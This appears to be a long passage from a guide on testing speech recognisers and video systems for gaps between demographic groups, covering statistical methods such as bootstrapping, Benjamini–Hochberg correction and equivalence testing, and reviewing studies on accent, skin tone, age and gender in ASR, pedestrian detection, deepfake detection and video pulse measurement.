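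Testers comparing groups shouldn't always adjust for every difference in the recordings. Suppose recordings of patients with dysarthria have more background noise than recordings of other patients. The tester should adjust for the noise if it arose because the tester recorded these patients in a busier room. But if their consultations really do take place in noisier rooms, adjusting for the noise would understate how badly the system serves them. The hospital should therefore first report the gap between groups under realistic conditions, then use adjusted figures to look for the cause.

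### Uncertainty, combinations and repeated tests

Every reported gap needs a confidence interval. With 35 speakers in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points within each group, a measured gap of 10 points has a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 points. The hospital would know that a gap exists but not whether it is minor or severe.

A tester can also calculate an interval without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. In a speaker-level bootstrap, a program draws speakers at random from each group, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original group had. Each time it draws a speaker, it includes all of that speaker's recordings. It then calculates the gap between the groups, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. Lin and colleagues recommend resampling whole speakers because recordings from the same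 person are not independent.

Testers also need to compare combinations of attributes, known as intersections. *FairLENS* (2024), which introduces a speech dataset for law enforcement, argues that a test set should be balanced within combinations as well as overall.

The Sonos dataset has five age bands, two genders and eight dialect groups, which make 80 combinations. In its test set, only 2% of the recordings from the 32 Asian speakers came from people aged 55 or over, probably just one person.

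Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme the outcomes in a group of a given size must be before a test can detect unequal treatment. Suppose a system fails 40% of people overall and fails all three members of a small group. Even if the group's true failure rate were also 40%, all three would fail 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so the result would not be significant at the 5% level. A tester can merge small groups to get a usable figure, as *Identifying and typifying* did with six regional American dialects. But the merged figure can hide a problem in one of the groups, so merging makes most sense where there is independent evidence that they are alike.

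Testing many groups also produces false alarms. The seven ethnic groups in Fair-Speech make 21 pairs. If there were no real differences, testing each pair at the 5% level would still give about one significant result on average. Veliche and colleagues found nine, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them, though confounders might.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 21 tests, each result must be significant at the 0.24% level, and the number of speakers needed to detect a 10-point gap rises from 35 to about 68 per group. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Lin and colleagues describe, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that the tester reports. It uses each test's p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if there were no true gap. The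 tester sorts the p-values from all *m* tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05 / *m*, and reports that result and every one before it.

Suppose five tests have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the tester reports the first four results. With the Bonferroni correction, the threshold would be 0.01 for every test, and the tester would report only the first.

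Testing more groups also tends to widen the measured gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose a system serves every group equally well, and a tester measures it with 35 speakers per group, whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 3 points with two groups and nearly 8 points with ten. A vendor that tests more groups will therefore tend to report a larger gap than a less careful competitor, so the hospital should compare systems only on the same groups.

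### Setting a pass mark before the test

Under a common rule, a system passes if the test finds no statistically significant difference between groups. This rewards weak tests, because a vendor that records very few people will rarely find a significant difference. But with enough speakers, even a trivial gap becomes significant.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the vendor. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) sets a tolerance for the gap and passes a system only if the whole confidence interval lies within it. A test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each end. Suppose the hospital will tolerate 5 points, and two vendors each measure a gap of 3 points with a spread of 15:

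| Speakers per group | 90% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Result with a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | −2.9 to 8.9 points | No | Fail |
| 400 | 1.3 to 4.7 points | Yes | Pass |

The "no significant difference" rule would pass the vendor with 35 speakers per group, whose system could have a gap of almost 9 points, and fail the vendor that has shown its gap to be under 5.

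This approach is already in use in health care. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes how a company checked software that reviews requests for treatment. The company compared error rates between groups of patients and checked whether the confidence intervals fell within a tolerance it had set in advance.

The tolerance should reflect the harm a gap would cause. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to base it on a practical requirement instead of choosing a round number, and to declare it before seeing any data. Researchers who choose it afterwards can make it just wide enough for a favoured system to pass. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) adds that passing is meaningless if the tolerance is too wide. In the hospital's case,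 a 5-point gap in a 200-word letter means ten more wrong words for a doctor to find and correct. Doctors could say whether they would reliably do that at the end of a clinic.

The hospital also needs a limit on each group's error rate, since System B would pass a test of the gap alone if the tolerance were 10 points. Its contract might require that, with 95% confidence, every group has a WER below 20% and no group is more than 5 points worse than the majority. Wrong drug names and doses would need a separate, much lower limit. The contract should also specify the groups, the test recordings, the averaging method and the reasons for excluding a recording, because a vendor could otherwise improve its result by changing any of them later.

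If a system must pass for every group, the hospital doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a system that is unacceptable for one group still has only a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But the risk that a good system fails by chance rises with the number of groups, so vendors will want larger samples.

When the sample-size formula is applied to the 5-point limit on the gap, the test is one-sided and *d* is the distance between the true gap and the limit. A system with no true gap needs about 110 speakers per group for an 80% chance of passing, and one with a true gap of 2 points needs about 310. The hospital may struggle to recruit 110 patients with dysarthria. If it can't, it should record the result for that group as inconclusive, not as a pass. It could still let those patients' doctors use the recogniser while it collects more data, provided they check every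 transcript against the recording.

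## Speech systems: errors by accent, dialect, age and gender

Before recording any patients, the hospital can use published tests to see which ones a recogniser is likely to misunderstand. The best-known test, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), used an earlier generation of systems. It ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans through speech-to-text tools from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Clips from the two groups were matched on the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip, which left 2,141 clips from each group. On average, the tools had a WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

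The gap appeared in all five tools. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for White speakers. Apple's, the least accurate, had WERs of 45% and 23%. The disparity was even greater for useless transcripts. The average WER across the tools exceeded 50% for 23% of the clips from Black speakers, but for only 1.6% of those from White speakers.

### Sound, vocabulary and grammar

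Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether the tools lacked words that Black speakers used. For both groups, 98–99% of the words spoken appeared somewhere in the tools' transcripts, so missing vocabulary can't explain the gap.

They then looked at grammar. They couldn't inspect the tools' own language models, so they used three public ones and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model treats as plausible at each point. With GPT-2, perplexity was 45 for Black speakers' words and 55 for White speakers', so the Black speakers' sentences were, if anything, easier to predict. Dialect grammar did make some phrases harder to predict. "He a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words, which probably lowered their average perplexity.

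To isolate the effect of how speakers sounded, the researchers found 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and White speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. The tools' average WER on these phrases was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for White speakers. The researchers concluded that the tools' models of speech sounds caused most of the gap, because it was just as large when the words were identical. The ratio did stay near two to one, but the gap in percentage points shrank from 16 to about 10. The test also leaves out dialect grammar, since it uses only phrases that both groups said.

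Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured the effect of grammar directly. They studied two features of the dialect in 10,036 stretches of speech from 223 Black speakers: a shortened consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", and a missing "is" or "are", as in "she happy". In all five recognisers they tested, WER was 10 to 14 points higher when the verb was missing. Recognisers often got a word wrong when its consonant cluster was shortened, but this raised the overall WER by at most about three points. When both features occurred together, their effects were additive.

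These results don't show that grammar matters more than sound overall. Koenecke and colleagues' coders found about seven times as many sound features as grammatical ones in their clips, so a missing verb is associated with more errors than a sound feature but occurs less often. Mojarad and Tang also used software to identify shortened clusters, and it agreed with one human coder on only 64% of cases and with another on only 41%. Random mistakes in those labels would make the effect of shortened clusters look smaller than it is. People who drop a verb may also use other dialect features in the same sentence, which the researchers didn't label.

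Pronunciation probably explains some but not all of the difference in errors between groups, and its share may vary by language. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which pronunciation accounted for most errors on Newcastle English, and other research in which it explained only a fraction of the group differences in Dutch and Mandarin.

### Region and recording quality

The Black speakers in the 2020 study lived in the eastern United States and the White speakers in California, so region could have caused some of the gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing people from Washington State. Four commercial systems, tested in 2022, had an average WER of 20% for African American speakers, 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama people and 23% for ChicanX speakers. IBM's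 system, however, did equally well for the African American and Caucasian American speakers. Each group also had only four people, who read single words in a fixed sentence. The study therefore suggests a gap exists within one region but gives a poor estimate of its size.

Recording quality is a more serious confounder. The highest error rates in the 2020 study came from Princeville, a mostly Black town in North Carolina, where the interviewers had used cassette tape. Koenecke and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect their main results. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) ran Whisper on interviews from the same collection. Its WER was 56% for Princeville, about twice the rate for two sites in Georgia. But its WER was only 29% on 316 clips of Black Princeville residents from a professionally recorded documentary.

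The residents may have spoken more formally on film, so tape may not explain the whole difference. Tape also can't explain the results from Washington, DC, which came from digital recordings. The median WER there was 31%, compared with 15% and 18% at the two California sites. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used the fewest dialect features, the median was 20%. Dialect therefore seems to matter more than race, so a hospital that knows only its patients' ethnicity can predict only roughly who will have trouble.

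### Whether newer systems have closed the gap

*Connecting the Dots* tested whether larger models and datasets reduce such gaps without special effort, as developers often expect. It evaluated 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, it compared the accent with the highest average WER against a standard accent, which was mainstream US English in seven datasets and southern British English in one. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

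The gap declined significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets. In one of those two, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap between Irish and southern British English grew with each of the last three releases and ended close to its average for the whole period.

Newer systems were sometimes much worse than older ones for particular accents. On one set of short English sentences, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, than a version of Whisper released five months earlier. MMS was meant to extend recognition to many more languages, so accuracy in English was not its main goal. The researchers took every pair of systems in which the later one did worse on an accent and averaged the increases in WER. The average increase was larger for the worst-served accent than for the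 standard one in all eight datasets, and significantly so in six.

Developers could easily have missed these setbacks. The researchers counted 61 benchmark evaluations in the reports for the 16 systems, and only 12 used a dataset meant to cover a variety of accents. Four of the ten model families had no such evaluation.

The study's gaps are larger than a typical speaker with a minority accent would experience, because they are based on the worst-served accent in each dataset, and some datasets have more than 20 accents. Some of the groups are very small. One dataset has only 22 recordings, and one of the researchers supplied all of its mainstream US speech. All the Irish speakers are men, while the southern British speakers include women. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a slow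 decline in the gaps. It is good evidence that gaps don't close reliably over time, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the systems came from different developers with different aims.

Ginjala and colleagues provide a better test of size, by comparing small and large versions of the same recogniser:

| | Black speakers' WER, small version | Black speakers' WER, large version | Indian-accent WER, small version | Indian-accent WER, large version |
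|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (small, large-v3) | 18.6% | 10.2% | 17.6% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR (0.6B, 1.7B) | 11.0% | 8.5% | 11.1% | 7.8% |
| Granite-Speech (2B, 8B) | 13.4% | 12.1% | 10.4% | 12.9% |

The larger version always did better for Black speakers, but it did better for Indian accents in only one of the three model families. A hospital can't assume that an upgrade will help every group, and should repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

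### Recognisers built on language models

A speech recogniser's decoder turns processed sound into words. The oldest design that Ginjala and colleagues tested has no language model. Whisper's decoder learns which words tend to follow one another from its training transcripts. The newest designs use a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. Because most of that text is in standard English, such a model might bias its transcripts of unfamiliar speech towards standard phrases and widen the gaps in error rates between groups.

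The researchers tested nine recognisers on about 43,000 clips from Common Voice and Fair-Speech. Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups with every recogniser. The results for five of the nine on Fair-Speech were as follows:

| Recogniser | Source of language model | White WER | Black WER | Asian WER | Black–White gap | Ratio of worst to best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
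| Wav2Vec2-large | None | 26.3% | 41.6% | 28.7% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Transcripts | 9.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 0.8 points | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Text | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Text | 4.9% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.8 points | 3.5 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | Text | 7.6% | 12.1% | 6.1% | 4.5 points | 2.3 |

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that large language models don't widen racial gaps, mainly because Granite-Speech-8B has the lowest ratio among the accurate recognisers. But the ratio compares the worst-served group with the best-served one, which for Whisper is Asian speakers, so it doesn't measure Whisper's gap between Black and White speakers. That gap is smaller for Whisper-large-v3 than for any of the five recognisers with a large language model.

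Even so, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes fewer errors than Whisper-large-v3 for all seven ethnic groups, so on these figures the hospital should prefer it. The recognisers also differ in their training data and in how they process sound, so the comparison can't show what the language model contributes.

How much error rates differ between accents depends heavily on the recogniser. On Common Voice, word error rates across six accent groups ranged from 4% to 8% with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and from 4% to 19% with Whisper-large-v3. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that recognisers do better on accents when they compress the sound less before passing it to the language model. Their results fit this explanation, but they cover products from only three developers, and those products differ in many other ways.

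Whisper-large-v3 did badly on Indian accents largely because it added words that speakers hadn't said. It added 9.6 words for every 100 spoken, compared with about one for US accents. The recognisers with large language models added at most about three. Of Whisper's 495 extra words, 43% came from loops that repeated the same phrase, 48% were minor words such as "the", and 9% changed the meaning. In one clip, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". A doctor may miss an error like that more easily than a garbled word, because the sentence still reads naturally.

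### Noise, silence and missing sound

The researchers also degraded the recordings with noise, echo, added silence and gaps in the sound. With 30% of the sound missing, the ratio of error rates between the worst- and best-served ethnic groups fell for every recogniser, but only because errors rose steeply for everyone.

Milder audio problems could also greatly increase errors for one accent group. Adding silence equal to a quarter of each clip's length more than quadrupled the smallest Whisper model's WER for African accents, from about 20%, and hardly changed it for Canadian accents. Moderate noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while its WER for Canadian accents fell slightly. A recogniser with similar accuracy across accents in a quiet room may not maintain it on a busy ward, and consultations contain long pauses while the doctor examines the patient.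 The hospital's test recordings should include background noise and long pauses.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on a wider range of difficult audio, 114 kinds in all. It found that how well they coped also differed between men's and women's voices, and between English and Spanish.

### Gender, older speakers and children

Results differ on whether speech recognisers work better for men or women. Koenecke and colleagues found an average word error rate of 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, and a smaller difference between White men (21%) and White women (17%). Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes about twice as many errors for men as for women on Fair-Speech, but the same number for both on Common Voice.

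The type of speech explains some of this. Common Voice contributors read sentences aloud, which leaves little room for differences in style. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier research finding that, in conversation, men tend to speak less formally, shorten more words and hesitate more often than women. The Black men in their study also used more dialect features than the Black women. In Fair-Speech, much of the gender gap probably comes from differences in the ethnic mix of the men and women. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that phone-call compression degrades women's voices more than men's, so the same recogniser might work better for women in a consulting room and better for men over the phone.

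Results for age conflict even within one dataset. On Fair-Speech, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest WER with Whisper-large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). On Common Voice, both recognisers made the most errors for people in their twenties. Confounders may explain some of these differences, as they seem to do for differences by first language. With Whisper-large-v3 on Fair-Speech, native English speakers had about twice the WER of native Mandarin speakers, apparently because a large share of the native English speakers are Black.

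None of these results covers the hospital's patients over 75. *Connecting the Dots* cites earlier studies that found more errors for elderly people, but "older" can mean over 50 in one dataset and over 80 in another. Voices also age at different rates, and illness can change them more than age does. The effects of disability and age are easily confused in such data, which is another reason to record disability and age separately.

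Research on children is more consistent, and *Connecting the Dots* lists them among the groups for whom recognisers have worked less well. This is probably because children differ from adults in ways that no choice of dataset can remove. Their vocal tracts are shorter, which raises the frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another, and young children are still learning to pronounce words and form sentences. Developers also have less children's speech to train on, since many datasets exclude children. Lin and colleagues add that software for working out who is speaking may merge children with other speakers or drop them. A child's words could then be missing from the hospital's notes even if the recogniser could have transcribed them.

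### From errors to harm

Some harm from these errors is well documented. Mojarad and Tang cite research in which African Americans said that recognition errors made them feel "othered" and that they changed how they spoke to be understood. Researchers can learn about such harms by asking users, but it is harder to show that errors led to a wrong decision, a lost job or an injury.

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, went further than most by measuring how transcription errors affect a second system. A tutoring charity in the United States records its online maths lessons, transcribes them with Whisper, and uses another model to identify good teaching habits, such as asking pupils to explain their reasoning. The researchers compared Black and White tutors using both human and automatic transcripts. Both Whisper and the model that used its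 transcripts were less accurate for the Black tutors. Judged from the human transcripts, the Black tutors taught better than the White tutors, but this advantage disappeared when the automatic transcripts were used.

The study documents an effect on the feedback people receive, although its final analysis covered only 34 tutors. The charity uses the feedback for coaching, not for evaluating staff, so the study doesn't show that anyone lost pay or a job. Those losses could occur if an employer used similar scores to decide promotions.

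#### Medicine

*Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* describes a study of home health care in the United States in which one of Amazon's systems had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI note-taking for nurses, reports that all four systems in that study did worse for Black patients. The differences were largest for emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is coping.

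Transcription errors can be dangerous. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* cites an evaluation in which automatically transcribed clinical notes had a word error rate of about 7.4%, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. Many of the errors were clinically significant, such as wrong drug names or measurements. These figures aren't broken down by speaker group.

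The claim that patients from some groups are harmed more combines these two kinds of evidence. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, for instance, describes AI-written notes that left out important symptoms or added details of examinations that never happened. It then argues from the 2020 error rates that notes may be less accurate for Black patients. That is plausible, but the 2020 tools were not medical note-takers, and a doctor who checks the notes may catch the errors. To test the claim, researchers would have to count dangerous errors in finished notes for each group. Most published evaluations of AI note-takers can't be used for this because, as a second article, *Beyond Time Saved*, points out, they mainly cover English-speaking patients in straightforward consultations.

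#### Job interviews, voice login and emergency calls

For hiring, the only evidence is Lin and colleagues' report that transcripts are less accurate for second-language applicants. A worse transcript may lower an applicant's score, as the tutoring study suggests, but an unequal error rate doesn't show that employers rejected anyone because of it. The evidence is stronger for automated tests of spoken English because, according to the same survey, a speaker's first language affects the scores themselves. Universities may use those scores to decide whom to admit.

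Researchers have shown that voice login becomes less accurate as time passes after the original recording. Laboratory error rates don't measure how many customers lose access to their money, which depends on whether the bank offers another way to log in. A bank could find out by counting rejections of genuine customers by age and by time since they enrolled, and could reduce these rejections by re-recording customers' voices every few years.

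Claims about emergency calls have the least support. Lin and colleagues mention a delayed emergency response as a possible result of speech system failures, but their example is medical dictation. There are still good reasons for concern, because emergency calls combine phone compression, background noise and distressed speakers, and the first two can affect some groups more than others. Before relying on a recogniser, an emergency service could run it on past calls and compare how often it gets the address and type of emergency right for callers with different accents.

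## Video systems: errors and portrayals by skin tone, age and gender

Speech testers struggle to separate a person's accent from the microphone, the room and the choice of words. Video testers can avoid this problem by rendering people on a computer and changing only their skin tone. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) did this to test software that labels actions in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*.

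### The same movement with different skin

The researchers applied recorded human movements to realistic computer-generated bodies. They rendered 8,400 short clips of 20 actions, with ten movements per action, seven skin textures, two camera positions and three backgrounds. They tried five models trained on Kinetics-400, the YouTube collection whose makers gave no breakdown by race. Two did little better than chance on the rendered clips, so the researchers tested only MViT, SlowFast and TC-CLIP for bias. For each action, they kept the camera position and background that gave the best accuracy, which left 200 movements, each in seven skin textures.

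Their measure, the divergence rate, compares two skin textures, *s*₁ and *s*₂:

divergence rate = (movements that get different labels with *s*₁ and *s*₂) / (all movements).

A model that changes its label on 30 of the 200 movements has a divergence rate of 15%. A model that used only movement would have a rate of zero. All three models changed some labels. In one case, the label for a cartwheel changed to "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the performer had darker skin. TC-CLIP was the most accurate model and also had the highest divergence rate for every pair of textures. Buyers therefore can't assume that a more accurate model is more consistent, though three models are too few to establish a trade-off between accuracy and consistency.

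Several of the 21 pairs of textures at first diverged significantly more than others, but nearly all of these differences lost significance after a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons.

Because only the skin texture changed, the test is good evidence that texture caused the changes in labels, but it doesn't show that the models work worse for people with dark skin. If 15 labels go from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the divergence rate is 15% and the accuracy is the same for both textures. The researchers didn't measure how many labels would change with a different shirt, so it is hard to say whether skin matters more than other aspects of appearance. Backgrounds mattered a great deal, and an autumn park made the models more likely to answer "golf". The corrected result doesn't prove that all pairs are alike, because the correction is strict and, as the researchers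 say, the clips may not be realistic enough to reveal a pattern. They didn't retrain any model, so they can't trace the capoeira mistake to the people in Kinetics.

Some recognition errors, such as mistaking a cartwheel for capoeira, are harmless, but a patient could be hurt if a system mistakes a fall for lying down. The hospital's vendor could render the same fall with many skin tones, body shapes and levels of night lighting, then report the share of falls missed for each, along with the divergence rate.

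### Pedestrian detection

A car that fails to detect a pedestrian could kill them. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, whose annotators labelled four driving datasets, also measured the miss rates of eight detectors, meaning the share of pedestrians each failed to find. Its early results became widely known through pages such as King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. The later journal version, which the researchers presented at a conference in June 2025, confirms the first half of that headline but not the second:

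| Average difference in miss rate | Early version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Dark-skinned and light-skinned people | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |
| Women and men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |

Nearly all of the early skin tone gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which had gaps of 31 and 28 percentage points. The other six averaged 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet both missed exactly 38.78% of dark-skinned pedestrians, a coincidence that may indicate an error in the analysis. In the journal version, YOLOX missed 4.0% of dark-skinned and 4.9% of light-skinned people in daytime images.

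King's College London named a shortage of dark-skinned people in training images as a major cause of the original gap, but the study never tested this explanation, and there is now little gap to explain. The small remaining gap doesn't prove that detectors work equally well for all skin tones, especially in the dark. Only one of the four datasets had skin tone labels, and its night-time percentages imply about 119 dark-skinned pedestrians, so the test could have missed a gap of several points. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites another study in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light.

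The evidence on children is much stronger. All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and this difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. On average, the detectors missed 41% of children and 19% of adults by day, and 63% of children and 38% of adults at night. Cascade RCNN, one of the most accurate, missed 26% of children by day, compared with 4.5% of adults.

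Body size is a likely cause of the gap between children and adults. Children fill fewer pixels, and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. To confirm this, a tester would have to compare children with adults who are far enough away to look equally tall. If the detectors still missed more children, there would have to be another cause, perhaps a shortage of children in the training data. The researchers varied the share of adults in the test data, and the gap hardly changed. This rules out an effect of imbalance in the test data, but the researchers did not change the detectors' training data.

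The average age gap was 21 to 22 points in both wet and dry weather, but in rainy images it was no longer statistically significant for three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors. This probably reflects a small sample rather than fairer detection. Every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, so the test probably included only about 20 of them.

The detectors missed about 17% of both men and women by day, but 37% of women and 33% of men at night. The study doesn't establish why the gap appeared at night, though height, clothing and distance from the camera could all play a part.

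Pose also affects detection. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors were worse at finding people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, and people with their legs together. The researchers repeated the analysis on people at least 110 pixels tall to check that size didn't explain these differences. For one detector, ALFNet, the miss rate was about 30 points higher when a knee or ankle was hidden, and about 5 points higher when an eye was hidden. People with hidden legs may also be harder to see in other ways, but a hospital whose patients spend the day under blankets should test whether its system misses them more often.

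These studies tested research detectors on single images, whereas a car gets many chances to spot someone as it approaches and may also have radar or laser sensors. The miss rates are a reason to expect more danger for children, but they don't measure how many more collisions would occur.

### Deepfake detection

Deepfake detectors can pass a fake video or flag a genuine one. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises earlier evidence on both errors. In 2021, Trinh and Liu found sizable gaps in error rates between racial groups with three popular detectors, and another analysis that year found that leading systems did worse on darker skin. *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* cites an audit that found that three detectors performed unevenly across traits including age.

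*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that detectors with high overall accuracy still flag genuine videos of some groups as fake far more often than others. This can be hidden by the usual summary score, AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine video. If genuine videos of one group score 0.1 to 0.3, those of another score 0.4 to 0.6, and all fakes score above 0.7, the AUC is a perfect 1.0. But a detector that flags everything above 0.5 will wrongly flag many genuine videos of the second group and none of the first.

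The paper's training method achieved an AUC above 99% and a false-positive rate below 2.5%. Of the methods compared, it also had the smallest gap across six combinations of gender and skin tone. Even at a rate of 2.5%, a bank that checked 10,000 genuine customers by video would wrongly flag 250 of them.

Training data is a plausible cause of the gaps. Most of the people in the datasets are White, and if the few clips of another group are mostly fakes, a detector can learn to treat that group's appearance as a sign of fakery. Skin texture may be one such cue. Dim light and video compression may also contribute, because they remove fine detail from faces, perhaps more from some than from others. These studies don't separate that effect from the effect of the data. The new method's success doesn't prove that the data is the cause, because better training can sometimes compensate for a poor image.

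Detectors also often fail to stay fair on new datasets and new kinds of fake. *FairReL* therefore trains on one dataset and tests on others, and buyers should ask for such cross-dataset results. Detection errors are more likely to make someone lose money, access to an account or credibility as a witness than to injure them.

### Measuring a pulse from video

Remote photoplethysmography measures heart rate from video. A vendor might offer it for use with the cameras already on a hospital ward. Each heartbeat sends blood into the skin, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. Software tracks the colour of the patient's face from frame to frame and looks for the rhythm of these changes.

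Skin tone affects the pulse signal itself. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, reduces the light that reaches the deeper blood vessels and absorbs some of the light coming back. It does not weaken reflections from the skin's surface, which contain no pulse information.

Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, cite a comparison of older and newer methods. The figures are average errors in beats per minute:

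| Method | Fitzpatrick types I–III | Fitzpatrick types V–VI |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-based formulas | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| Deep learning | 6.0 | 9.5 |

The formulas don't learn from recordings of people, so a shortage of dark-skinned people in training data can't directly explain the 8.9-beat gap. Optics probably explains most of it, though developers may have favoured formulas that suited light skin.

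*CardiacMamba* (2026) reports similar results from a dataset of 91 people. Two colour-based methods had errors 4.4 and 5.0 beats higher for dark skin than for light skin. The gap was 1.0 for ballistocardiography (BCG), which relies on tiny movements caused by the heartbeat rather than on colour changes. These gaps are rough estimates because only 14 people in the dataset had dark skin. *CardiacMamba* itself adds radar, which detects chest-wall movement and doesn't depend on skin colour.

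The data is skewed as well. Bondarenko and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that the most popular datasets mainly show people with light skin. One of them, PURE, has just ten people and appears in 17% of the studies. (For most datasets the researchers had to guess skin tone from ethnic labels, so their overall shares are approximate.)

Google tried to fix the imbalance. Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, describe a system that films a user's face for eight seconds after they unlock their phone. The team deliberately recruited many people with the darkest skin, who made up about a third of the test participants. The system discards any reading in which it has low confidence. The errors below, as percentages of the true heart rate, cover only the readings it kept:

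| | Light skin | Medium skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips that gave a reading, everyday use | 58% | 45% | 25% |
| Average error, everyday use | 5.0% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| Average error, laboratory | 3.8% | 4.4% | 8.9% |

Google had decided in advance that each group's error should be less than 5 points above that of the others. In everyday use, the error for people with dark skin was 2.75 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.0 to 4.7, so the system passed. The laboratory result is less certain, because Liao and colleagues call the 8.9% error significantly below their 10% limit even though its confidence interval extends to 12.6%.

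The bigger difference is in how often the system produces a reading. If each attempt is independent, a person with dark skin needs four attempts on average to get one, compared with 1.7 for a person with light skin. Comparing only the errors would miss this difference in usefulness. The researchers attribute it to the weaker signal but can't rule out differences in phones, lighting or physical activity. In the laboratory, errors for dark skin were highest under incandescent bulbs, which give off little of the green light that blood absorbs best.

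Teasley and Poh (2026) report in *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* that 15 leading published models did worse than Google's system on the same tests, and that none kept the average error below 10% for every skin tone group. Broader recruitment may well have helped Google's system, but the models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

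*Non-Contact Physiological Monitoring in Pediatric Intensive Care Units* (2026) reports an average heart-rate error of 3.9 beats per minute for children with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, and 2.8 for types I and II. Errors differed more by age, from 3.8 for newborns to 1.7 for adolescents, but this gap is smaller in percentage terms because newborns' hearts beat much faster. Errors were also higher for children on ventilators, possibly because tubes and adhesive patches covered part of the face. An average error of 4 beats would rarely change a child's treatment, but an occasional large error could hide a dangerous change in heart rate. Hospitals should therefore check how often the error exceeds, for example, 15 beats in each group. A system that withholds doubtful readings is safer, provided nurses then attach an ordinary sensor.

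*SAMA* (2026) evaluates a new method on five public datasets, but it can't test for a gap between skin tones because only two people in those datasets had skin tone labels. Estimating skin tone from the pixels didn't help. The PURE videos were so dim that the light-skinned people in them had a median typology angle of −46°, which would normally indicate very dark skin.

Poor performance can also lead researchers to exclude people from studies. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task*, a psychology study, included only White participants in its one experiment that measured pulse from video, because the technique works badly on darker skin. That experiment's results may not apply to people who aren't White, and studies like it add no recordings of the people for whom the technique most needs improvement.

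### Portrayals in generated video

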